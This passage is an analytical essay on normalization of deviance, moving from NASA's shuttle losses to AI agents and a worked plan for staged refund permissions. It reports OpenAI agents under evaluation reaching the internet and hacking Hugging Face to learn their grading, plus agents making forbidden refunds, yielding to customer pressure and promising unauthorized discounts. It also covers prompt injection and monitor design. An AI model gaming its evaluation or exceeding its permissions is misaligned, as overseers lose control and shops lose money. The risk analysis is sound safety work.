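The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission, wrote his own appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He noted that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He also found that NASA's flight review criteria tended to loosen gradually, because officials treated an earlier flight's survival as a reason to accept the same risk again.

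Feynman argued that a successful flight didn't prove the design was safe. On one flight, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The beam wasn't supposed to crack, so the bridge has no safety factor. Nobody understood why the erosion varied between flights, so nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next one.

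Feynman likened the managers' reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the second. Vaughan rejected that comparison, explaining in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* that engineering analysis and successful missions had convinced both engineers and managers that it was safe to fly. The two views are compatible, because Feynman was judging the evidence while Vaughan was describing what people believed, and people can sincerely believe, for bad reasons, that they aren't taking a terrible gamble when they are.

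The shuttle's main engines provide a clearer example of a changing standard because the standard was numerical. NASA had started with a rule used by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Before certifying an engine for a given running time, engineers had to run two samples for twice that long without a failure, and the FAA counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. Then NASA's blades began to crack, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, although keeping the factor of two would have meant a limit of about 690.

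NASA also stopped counting a crack as a failure and counted only a blade that broke completely. By that definition, no engine had ever failed, and NASA treated cracks as a maintenance problem. Feynman conceded that this "may in fact be true", since three engines had run for a long time with cracked blades and none had broken. But NASA didn't know that cracks would always grow slowly enough for the blades to last a mission.

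NASA came to accept foam loss in much the same way. Its requirements didn't allow the shuttle's fuel tank to shed debris that could endanger the spacecraft, yet foam came off on more than 80% of the 79 flights with usable images. The shuttles returned with dents, and NASA came to treat repairing them as routine. In October 2002 a large piece broke away, and managers decided not to class it as an anomaly that they had to resolve before the next launch. Two flights later, foam from the same part of the tank broke a hole in Columbia's wing. The shuttle disintegrated on its return on February 1, 2003, killing seven more astronauts.

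The Columbia Accident Investigation Board drew on Vaughan's work and found the same pattern of reclassifying a danger after it had done no serious harm. Knowing about the problem evidently wasn't enough to prevent it, since NASA had already investigated Challenger at length and Vaughan's book had been out for seven years.

### Pressure toward the edge and drift between teams

Vaughan's account begins with a warning that people see and reinterpret. Standards can also slip when nobody sees a warning.

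*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as having three boundaries: costs that would ruin the company, a workload that staff wouldn't accept, and conditions that are no longer safe. Managers constantly push to reduce costs and staff constantly look for ways to save effort, while the pressure to stay clear of danger is usually weaker. As a result, everyday variations in how people work tend to gradually move it toward the unsafe boundary.

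Extra safeguards can make this harder to see. Weakening one of several layers of protection has no immediate effect, and no single person knows the state of all the layers. Rasmussen's example was the 1987 capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge in Belgium. People in different parts of the shipping company had each tried to save time or money, and their decisions together created the conditions for the accident.

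Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) describes a different mechanism, "practical drift", in which what people do gradually separates from the written procedure. Snook used it to partly explain why two US fighter jets shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in April 1994, killing all 26 people aboard. Investigators found no culprit in almost two years.

Practical drift can happen without pressure from management. The procedures cover how groups should work together, but on most days each group works alone and adapts the rules to its own tasks. The helicopter crews, for instance, habitually used a different radio frequency from the fighters. Such habits do no harm until the groups have to coordinate and each expects the others to follow the written rules.

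Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift* describes the difference similarly, with drift coming from economic and workload pressure in Rasmussen's model and from local adaptation in Snook's. Either could happen at the retailer. Rasmussen's model would apply if a manager wanted faster service before Christmas and a tired reviewer cut the time spent on each edit from 30 seconds to ten. Local adaptation might instead leave identity checks undone. The fraud team might ignore address changes because the written procedure assigns those checks to the reviewer, while the reviewer has stopped doing them because the agent's instructions already require one. Each team's work would look sensible, so the problem might not be noticed until a thief got past the agent.

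The remedies differ too. Rasmussen thought that safety campaigns work only while somebody keeps up the effort, and that people use up extra safety margins by adapting to them. He recommended making the boundary visible. The retailer could plant wrong edits every week and post the share that reviewers catch, so that everyone would notice if it fell. That wouldn't reveal the gap between the fraud team and the reviewer. To find that gap, someone would have to follow a single request through every team and check what happens against the written procedure.

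Careful staff can also hide a problem by working around it. Allspaw (2026), in *Common reverberations of introducing AI*, applies an older account by the safety researchers David Woods and Sidney Dekker to AI tools. In their account, people work around a new tool's complications, so it appears from a distance to run smoothly. When the workarounds fail, others blame human error. If the retailer's staff correct the agent's edits without logging the corrections, the recorded error rate will fall even if the agent makes more mistakes.

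### What people do after a lucky escape

Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested one part of this process experimentally in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*. They argued that organizations learn less from near misses than from failures because they count near misses as successes and so feel safer.

In one of Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, people controlled an imaginary Mars rover and had to choose whether to drive it through a storm that had a 40% chance of wrecking its wheels. Some also read a paragraph saying that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. A supplement to the paper shows that the comparison group saw the same failure data without that paragraph. About three-quarters of the people who knew about the near misses chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others.

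Driving on could have been reasonable if the earlier storms had given people reason to doubt the 40% figure. At that risk, a rover would survive three storms only about 22% of the time, so three escapes would be some evidence that the true risk was lower. But the people who drove on still put the risk at 40%, so they had only become more comfortable with the same danger.

In scenarios that included hurricanes and oil drilling, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen, and more precautions when they saw it as one that almost did. The retailer's incident log could therefore describe the harm that almost happened. For example, an entry could read "a thief would have had the account if a different reviewer had been on duty" instead of "the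 reviewer caught a bad edit", which sounds like a success.

Heinrich, Seifert and Then also cite field data from 1978 suggesting that people who had escaped flood damage by luck became more willing to let their insurance lapse. But a person deciding about an imaginary rover risks nothing, and neither that experiment nor the insurance data involves an organization with engineers, managers and formal reviews. These studies support only the part of Vaughan's account that says lucky escapes make people bolder.

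### The argument about AI agents

In 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay on his blog, Embrace The Red. Language models don't follow instructions reliably, especially when an attacker can plant text for them to read. Rehberger argues that companies should therefore treat a model's output as untrusted and put security checks after it. Instead, they increasingly let the output trigger important actions. Because this usually goes well, they mistake the lack of a successful attack for security and reduce human oversight, and "temporary" shortcuts become standard practice.

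Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, responded that the essay addressed his long-standing worry about whether anyone would care about planted instructions before they did serious and widely reported economic harm. Later that month, Willison (2025), in *2025*, admitted to running agents with automatic confirmation "all the time" despite knowing the risks. He wrote that the problem was that doing so hadn't harmed him yet.

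The parallel with NASA is imperfect. O-ring erosion was physical damage that engineers could measure, and it contradicted the design. An agent that has never fallen for a planted instruction may show no damage at all. Many AI companies also never adopted Rehberger's standard that nobody should trust a model's output, so it's debatable whether they have drifted from it. Barkett and colleagues point out that where no mature standard exists, ordinary industry practice becomes the baseline. Failing to set a standard may be just as dangerous as letting one erode, but it is a different problem.

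The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In May, Willison (2026) reported in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* that he no longer reviewed every line of code his agents wrote, even for software that other people would use. He compared this to relying on another team's work without reading its code, but noted that an agent, unlike a team, has no reputation to lose. He also saw an element of normalization of deviance in his own behavior, since each success might lead him to trust an agent at the wrong moment.

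Willison's experience is also consistent with learning rather than a slipped standard. Coding agents improved a great deal in that period, and he still relied on automated tests for simple tasks that the agents rarely got wrong. A summary of one of his podcast interviews, *AI state of the union*, records that he had predicted a "Challenger disaster" for AI three years running. The fact that none has happened so far doesn't prove the warning wrong, but the prediction is hard to test because people can renew it every year.

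Barkett and colleagues extended the argument in September to the companies that develop the most capable models. They identify four mechanisms, all of which they see in AI companies today: pressure to release products, false assurance from past success, organizational structures that keep safety information from decision-makers, and weak independent oversight. They compare these companies with past disasters, though, and did not study decisions inside the companies.

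In July, hundreds of OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Willison described the attack as accidental but very sophisticated. Barkett and colleagues treat it as evidence that the danger is no longer hypothetical. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) are more hopeful, because the agents' behavior became public while it was still far from causing serious harm, and people reacted fiercely.

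That reaction partly answers Willison's question, because people did care before a disaster. But the July incident didn't involve planted instructions, and public anger doesn't prove that companies' standards have become stricter.

### Telling drift from learning

The most serious objection to Vaughan's idea of the normalization of deviance is that people recognize it only after an accident. Barkett and colleagues accept this. The full record exists only after a failure, and they chose their cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same mechanisms in every industry it covered, including oil, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. If the mechanisms are that common, many organizations must have them without suffering a disaster.

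Feynman saw standards slipping for the space shuttle's main engines much as they had for its boosters, but NASA flew 135 missions without losing a shuttle to a main engine. This doesn't prove that the blade cracks were harmless. Engineers had redesigned the blades, and even if an engine had a 1 in 500 chance of destroying the shuttle on each mission, there was a 76% chance of no such loss in 135 missions. Still, anyone who had predicted an engine disaster from the weakening rules would have been wrong.

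Relaxing a rule can also be right. US rules used to keep most twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport, in case an engine failed over the ocean. In 1985, as engines became more reliable, the FAA began approving flights up to 120 minutes away for aircraft whose engines shut down in flight no more than about once in 20,000 hours. In 1988 it allowed 180 minutes, with a stricter target of about once in 50,000 hours. The FAA had relevant evidence and could monitor the shutdown rate afterwards, so the longer limit is a good example of learning.

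Several observable signs can help tell the two apart before an accident:

| Question | A sign of learning | A sign of drift |
|---|---|---|
| Which came first, the looser limit or the evidence for it? | Tests of the particular risk, then the change | The change, then a search for reasons |
| Did anyone reclassify anomalies? | New knowledge of the cause justified the new category | The category changed because nothing bad had happened |
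| Did anyone state in advance what would reverse the decision? | Yes, in writing, with a measure and a person responsible | No, or the condition moved when events met it |
| What do changes to the rules follow? | New information about safety | Deadlines, costs or a competitor's launch |

Barkett and colleagues propose the last question as a test of AI companies' published safety policies. Revisions should follow new safety information if a company is learning, but if it is drifting, they should follow competitive events and make the policy's language more permissive. Nobody has yet reported results from this test, and new safety information may be hard to separate from competitive events when a company releases a new model every few weeks.

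These signs aren't proof either way. A company can relax a rule under commercial pressure and still be right about the risk, or it can write down a condition for reversal that is far too weak. Outsiders may also not see the dates and reasons. The signs are still useful because a company can check them while there is time to change course.

The retailer can also measure whether its definitions have shifted by keeping 100 old edits that staff have already scored and asking today's reviewers to score them again without seeing the earlier results. If staff found twelve mistakes a year ago and today's reviewers find six in the same edits, the standard has changed. If half of all mistakes no longer count and the limit stays at three in 300, the error rate, measured by the old standard, would have to reach about 2.4% instead of about 1.2% before the alarm went off in half of all weeks.

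### Uber's test car

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software never recognized her as a pedestrian, because Uber hadn't designed it to expect people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, to limit false alarms, and disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking while its software was driving. The car therefore depended on its operator, who was looking at a phone.

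In autumn 2017, Uber reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. This change shows some signs of drift. The NTSB faulted Uber for inadequate risk assessment and for doing too little about complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. So Uber probably lacked good evidence that one person was enough. It returned to two people per car only after a fatal crash, when it resumed testing in December 2018.

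The label fits badly in other respects. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, whereas NASA's engineers studied the damaged seals and talked themselves into accepting them. Uber's operator also broke a company rule against using a phone, while the NASA managers Vaughan studied followed their rules. And the NTSB found that Uber's test program had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager, so the company had never set a standard that it could slip far from.

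### Waymo's return to freeways

Waymo's driverless cars entered construction zones in the spring of 2026. The company returned them to freeways that summer, and more of them entered construction zones in November. Most of the signs are against calling this normalization of deviance. Waymo treated the spring entries as a safety defect, although nobody had been hurt. It halted the service, filed a recall and changed the software before it let the public back on. A company that was normalizing the entries would more likely have classed them as minor navigation errors and kept driving.

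A failed repair isn't the same as ignoring a warning. The evidence for resuming service is the weak point, because Waymo hasn't published its tests of the new software. It also didn't publish any condition that would halt the service again, and in November it described the new entries as "largely isolated incidents".

That phrase would be more worrying as an internal classification than as a public statement. If Waymo's Safety Board began to accept entering a closure whenever the car stopped before reaching a worker, its reasoning would closely resemble NASA's claim about erosion to a third of the radius. So far, the record points more to an inadequate fix than to a lowered standard.

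### Prompts that nobody reads

Agent users who approve commands without reading them may be acting from fatigue or habit, or they may show "normalization of deviance", in which people notice a warning, weigh it and decide that it's acceptable. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the prompts piled up within a single session. This is mostly fatigue or habit, because a person who clicks "allow" on the fifty-first prompt hasn't noticed or weighed a warning. Reducing the number of prompts would probably help more than teaching users about the Challenger disaster.

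The label fits better when a person or company turns off the prompts because nothing has gone wrong so far. They usually haven't run a test first or set a condition for turning the prompts back on. If the agent then tries to delete the wrong folder and fails only because the folder is locked, the user may dismiss it as a quirk, much as NASA reclassified anomalies and accepted them.

Turning off confirmation prompts can also be sound. Willison points out that some coding agents run on a company's servers, where they can work without confirmations because they can't damage the user's own computer. The user has then reduced the possible harm before removing the check and isn't relying on luck.

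## A worked example: letting a support agent issue refunds

This example uses a fictional online homeware shop and invented figures. The shop has an AI support agent that reads customers' complaints and drafts about 8,000 refunds a month, averaging $30 each. An employee spends a minute on each draft and approves or rejects it. The shop wants the agent to pay refunds of up to $50 without approval, which would cover nearly all of them.

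### The old and new envelopes

The shop starts by writing down what would change and what wouldn't.

| | Old envelope | New envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | An employee approves every refund | The agent pays refunds up to $50, and an employee approves the rest |
| Repeat claims | No limit | Two automatic refunds per customer in 90 days |
| Daily total | No limit | $12,000, one and a half times a normal day |
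| Payment method | The one the customer paid with | The same |
| Data | Orders, delivery records, photos and messages | The same |
| Model | One named version | The same |
| End date | None | Six months after the first payment |

The payment system, not the agent's instructions, should enforce the limits on refunds. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a test in which a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to PayPal. The shop's written policy forbade this, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the payment anyway. When the researchers put the rule into code, the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

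The shop also names four changes that would count as material.

| Material change | Why the old evidence wouldn't cover it | Evidence to gather first |
|---|---|---|
| A higher cap | Each bad refund would cost more | Drafts in the new price range |
| A new payment method | A thief could redirect someone else's refund | Simulated attacks on a copy of the payment system |
| Access to account records | The agent would hold private data while exchanging messages with strangers | Simulated attempts to extract the data |
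| A new model | The shop tested a different one | The stored drafts again, then a short run in shadow mode |

### What 3,000 clean drafts allow

The shop runs the agent in shadow mode, where it drafts refunds but doesn't issue them. Employees decide the same claims without seeing its answers, and a checker compares the two. The checker counts a refund as a serious error if the shop's policy didn't allow it or it would have gone to the wrong person, and finds none in 3,000 drafts of up to $50 each.

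This result depends on what the checker is shown. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in the work of a simulated refund desk, such as a refund issued without the required eligibility check. A language model given only the customer's request and the final reply couldn't detect the missing check. The reply was the same either way, so the model flagged correct cases as often as faulty ones. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it caught all the faults of this kind and raised no false alarms in 100 correct cases. It still missed most of the promises Mohammadi had added to the replies. The shop's checker should therefore follow the agent's steps and also read each reply for promises the shop never authorized.

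By the rule of three, 3,000 clean drafts put the upper bound on the rate of serious errors at 0.1%. If the agent paid all 8,000 refunds, each at the $50 cap, the possible loss would be:

8,000 × 0.1% × $50 = $400 a month

That is about eight bad refunds. Having an employee approve every draft takes 133 hours a month, or $4,000 at $30 an hour, so the shop would still save money at the upper bound.

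With a cap of $5,000, the same evidence would not rule out a loss of $40,000 a month. The loss could be that high even if few customers claimed thousands of dollars. Suppose large claims had made up 1% of the sample. The shop would have checked only 30 of them, so the upper bound on the rate of bad refunds among them would be about 10%. With 80 large claims a month, that would mean up to eight bad refunds, or $40,000.

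To keep the possible loss the same, the shop has to check more drafts as the cap rises:

n = 3 × V × C / L

Here V is the number of refunds a month, C is the cap and L is the monthly loss the shop will accept. If L is $400, a $50 cap requires 3,000 clean drafts. A $200 cap requires 12,000, which would take six weeks, and a $5,000 cap requires 300,000, which would take more than three years.

### When nobody checks the claims

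The $400 figure covers only errors the checker could recognize, in claims like those in the sample. If a faked photo fools the agent, the employee and the checker, the draft counts as correct. The US National Retail Federation's *2025 Retail Returns Landscape* put the fraudulent share of all returns at 9%. If the shop's claims were typical, about 270 of its 3,000 "clean" drafts would have been fraudulent. The 9% figure includes purchases that customers send back, so it is only a rough guide to refunds for broken or missing goods.

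Fraudsters will also adapt once they learn that no person reads small claims. Modern Retail's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg* (2026) describes a customer who claimed that sheets had arrived torn and sent a photo that still had an AI watermark. Home of Direct Commerce's *80 per cent of retail fraud uses AI and returns abuse rising* reports that the fraud prevention company Forter said it had stopped a ring that obtained $800,000 with AI-generated images. The ring bought cheap items from shops that gave instant refunds, claimed the items were broken and kept them. Forter has a commercial interest in publicizing this, but the case illustrates why a cap on each refund isn't enough, since 16,000 refunds of $50 add up to $800,000.

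Some of these fraudsters belong to networks that share their methods. NRF reports that Happy Returns, a company that processes returns, attributes nearly one in five fraudulent orders in its 2026 data to such networks. One successful trick could therefore bring the shop hundreds of claims. A normal day's refunds come to $8,000, so false claims could add at most $4,000 before the daily limit stopped payments.

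Customers can also get an agent to break the rules by asking repeatedly. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested retail agents running on six different models with simulated customers who kept pressing for something the rules forbade. The agents failed in 28% to 48% of cases, and fixed checks in code reduced this by only about eight percentage points. In some of these failures, the agent didn't complete a legitimate request, so the share of cases that would have cost a shop money is lower.

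### Stages and stop conditions

The shop tests the agent with simulated attacks before it pays anything, then widens its permission in stages.

| Stage | Refunds the agent pays | What the shop checks | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shadow mode | None | All 3,000 drafts | No serious error |
| 2. 5% of customers, for one month | About 400 | Every refund, the next day | No serious error |
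| 3. 25% of customers, for two months | About 2,000 a month | 100 a week, chosen at random | No stop condition met |
| 4. 95% of customers | About 7,600 a month | 100 a week, chosen at random | Renewal after six months |

The daily limit grows with the share of customers, from $600 in stage two to $3,000 in stage three. In stage four, the shop still requires human approval for refunds to 5% of customers so it keeps a comparison group.

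The shop writes four stop conditions before stage two:

- If a refund goes to a payment method the customer didn't use, the shop revokes the agent's payment credential.
- If a week's sample contains two serious errors, employees approve every refund again.
- If claims from customers in the trial rise by 25% in a week and other customers' claims don't, employees again approve the kind of claim that caused the rise.
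- If nobody does the weekly check, employees approve every refund until someone has done it.

The third rule is meant to detect fraud that looks like good service. *What guardrails are truly essential for safe autonomous refunds*, a post on Shopify's developer forum, describes a plan to let an agent pay up to about $200, with an automatic pause after a run of errors. The pause helps with software faults, but it wouldn't catch a successful fraud, because that leaves no error in the log.

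### Who signs, and for how long

The support manager proposes each stage, but the finance manager approves it because bad refunds come out of the finance budget. A fraud analyst can take back the agent's permission without asking either of them. The person who built the agent can't approve any stage.

China's "refund-only" policies show the danger of letting one party decide on refunds while another pays for them. The shopping platform Pinduoduo began refunding perishable goods without requiring their return in 2021. The practice spread to every kind of product and was the industry norm by 2023, according to TechNode's *China's e-commerce giants dial back no-return refunds amid merchant backlash* (2025). Platforms could grant these refunds without the merchant's approval, but the merchant lost both the goods and the money. Caixin Global's *E-Commerce Platforms' Buyer-Friendly Policies Leave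 Door Open for Scammers* (2024) describes how fraudsters exploited the policy. In April 2025 the platforms gave the decision back to merchants (Fan, 2025, in *China's e-commerce giants revise consumer refund rules*). These were business policies, not AI permissions, but an agent's scope can widen in much the same way.

A second AI system would be a poor substitute for the finance manager. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an AI agent ran a small shop in the company's offices, and Anthropic later gave it an AI "CEO" to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The CEO approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. Procedures worked better, such as requiring the shopkeeper to research prices and delivery times before giving a quote.

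The permission ends after six months unless the finance manager renews it. Before renewing it, the shop reviews everything the agent can give away, including store credit and discount codes. The review also covers features that could change how the agent uses its old permissions, such as memory of past cases. *MemEvoBench* (2026), which tests agents with this kind of memory, includes the risk that an agent will turn earlier small refunds into a general rule for saving money. The agent might then pay every small claim without checking it.

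The $50 cap also doesn't limit what the agent promises. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* recounts a social media post about a customer who spent an hour talking a small British shop's chatbot into an 80% discount, then placed an order worth more than £8,000. The chatbot had no authority to offer discounts, and the owner canceled the order and refunded the deposit. But a company can't always get out of such a promise. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about discounted fares.

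### A stage that fails

Stage two ends without a serious error. In the third week of stage three, customers in the trial make 610 claims, 33% more than the usual 460, while other customers' claims stay level. The third stop condition therefore applies.

Staff recheck the week's claims and find 140 that use altered photos of broken lamps and dishes, from 80 new accounts. Customers in the trial could see an "instant refund" button, so the fraudsters knew which accounts to use. The false claims averaged $40 and cost the shop $5,600, which is 14 times the monthly loss it had calculated for all its customers. The agent still handled every claim as its instructions required. The daily limit didn't stop the payments because they added only $800 a day, leaving the daily total just under $3,000.

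The fraud analyst removes the agent's permission to refund damaged goods and cancels any of those refunds that haven't gone out. The agent still refunds parcels that the courier has recorded as lost, because none of the false claims were for lost parcels. Employees go back to approving damage claims. They may also miss convincing fakes, but they can ask for the item back before they pay.

To restore the permission, the shop limits automatic damage refunds to accounts at least 90 days old. It also adds a photo check, which must catch 90% of the fakes in a set its developers haven't seen. Damage claims then start again at stage two, and the fraud analyst decides whether they pass.

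### What to borrow from robotaxis

The written envelope works well for the refund agent too. The finance manager can see what the shop is asking for, and the fraud analyst can remove one kind of claim without closing the whole service, much as California took Waymo off freeways but not city streets. Named triggers may work even better for agents than for cars, because the settings page can block a change to the cap or the model until a second person approves it. Like a robotaxi company, the shop also needs evidence from the new conditions, because checking refunds for broken dishes provides little evidence about claims for expensive sofas.

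California requires the same 25,000 miles of testing for most passenger car amendments, but a fixed amount would suit the shop poorly because the number of drafts it needs depends on how much a mistake costs. By the formula above, the shop would need 300 clean drafts for a $5 cap and 300,000 for a $5,000 cap.

Months of review don't suit the shop either. California's utilities commission spent six and a half months on Waymo's largest expansion, which is longer than the shop's permission lasts. In that time the shop might change its model and have to start again. A long review makes more sense for a car than for a refund agent, because the shop can limit its loss in advance and stop payments within minutes.

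The case for a regulator is also weaker when a company risks its own money. A robotaxi exposes people to risks they never agreed to, while a bad $50 refund mainly harms the shop that chose to take the risk. That argument wouldn't hold if the agent gained access to account records, because customers would bear much of the harm from a leak, or if a marketplace paid refunds with merchants' money. Even in those cases, a regulator could hardly review every settings change at every shop, so occasional outside audits would be more practical.

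### Whether the procedure is worth its cost

The shop could object that all this costs more than the harm it prevents. A rough estimate for the first six months of payments, including the preparation, is:

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Checking 3,000 drafts at two minutes each | 100 |
| Simulated attacks | 40 |
| Checking every refund in stage two | 13 |
| Weekly samples in stages three and four | 73 |
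| Writing the rules, signing and reviewing | 25 |
| Total | About 250 |

At an average of $40 an hour, this comes to about $10,000. If every stage passed, the shop would save about $13,400 in approval work over the same period, a net gain of only $3,400, which the failed stage would eliminate.

For comparison, 25,000 test miles at an average of 25 mph would take a robotaxi company 1,000 hours. At the same $40 an hour, plus California's $3,275 fee, an amendment would cost a minimum of about $43,000, not counting the cars, the engineers and the safety case.

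Published losses from AI vary too widely to settle the question. OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) reports that Anthropic's machines lost more than $1,000 in total, so a $10,000 procedure would have been excessive for them. Reuters' *Most companies suffer some risk-related financial loss deploying AI, EY survey shows* (2025) reports combined losses of about $4.4 billion in a survey of 975 executives, or about $4.5 million per response. But each executive's company had sales of more than $1 billion, and the losses covered all uses of AI and causes such as compliance failures and biased outputs.

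Surveys funded by security vendors also report large losses. In one, 21% of respondents put the cost of their worst AI security incident at $1 million or more (IT Brief New Zealand). The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* reports that 35% of organizations with agent incidents lost money. Neither figure estimates what a shop with a $50 cap would lose.

The objection is strong if honest mistakes are the only danger. At the upper bound of $400 a month, they would cost $2,400 over six months, far less than the procedure costs. In that case, the shop could check 1,000 drafts instead of 3,000, which would save about $2,700 and raise the possible loss to $1,200 a month. That is still well below the $4,000 a month it spends on approvals.

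The fraud weakens the objection. If the shop had opened automatic refunds to everyone at once with no daily limit, the same fraudsters could have used four times as many accounts and taken about $22,400 in a week. The payment limits would take perhaps a day to set up, so a shop that wants to spend less should first reduce the number of drafts it checks, and only then consider dropping any of the limits.

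A shop with 200 refunds a month would save about $100 a month by automating them, so it would need more than eight years to recover $10,000. It could instead cap each refund at $20 and the monthly total at $300, let the agent refund only parcels the courier has recorded as lost, and have someone read the list of refunds every Friday.
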